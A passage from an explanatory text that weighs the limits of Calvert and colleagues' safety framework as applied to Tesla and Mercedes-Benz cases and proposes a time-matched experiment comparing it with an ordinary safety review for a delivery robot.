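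The Tesla and Mercedes-Benz cases have a similar limitation. Calvert and colleagues used their framework to explain changes the companies had already made, so the cases cannot show that the framework would have led anyone to make those changes sooner. They also knew of no accidents caused by the games, so there is no crash record to compare before and after the changes.

Researchers could directly compare Calvert's process with an ordinary safety review for something like the delivery robot. They could give several design teams the same brief, with half using Calvert's process and the others spending the same time on the review. Trained supervisors would then run each design through the same staged faults, and researchers would count how many faults the supervisors stopped in time and how often they intervened needlessly. The time should be equal because any team that spends an extra week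 thinking about what could go wrong will probably build a better robot.
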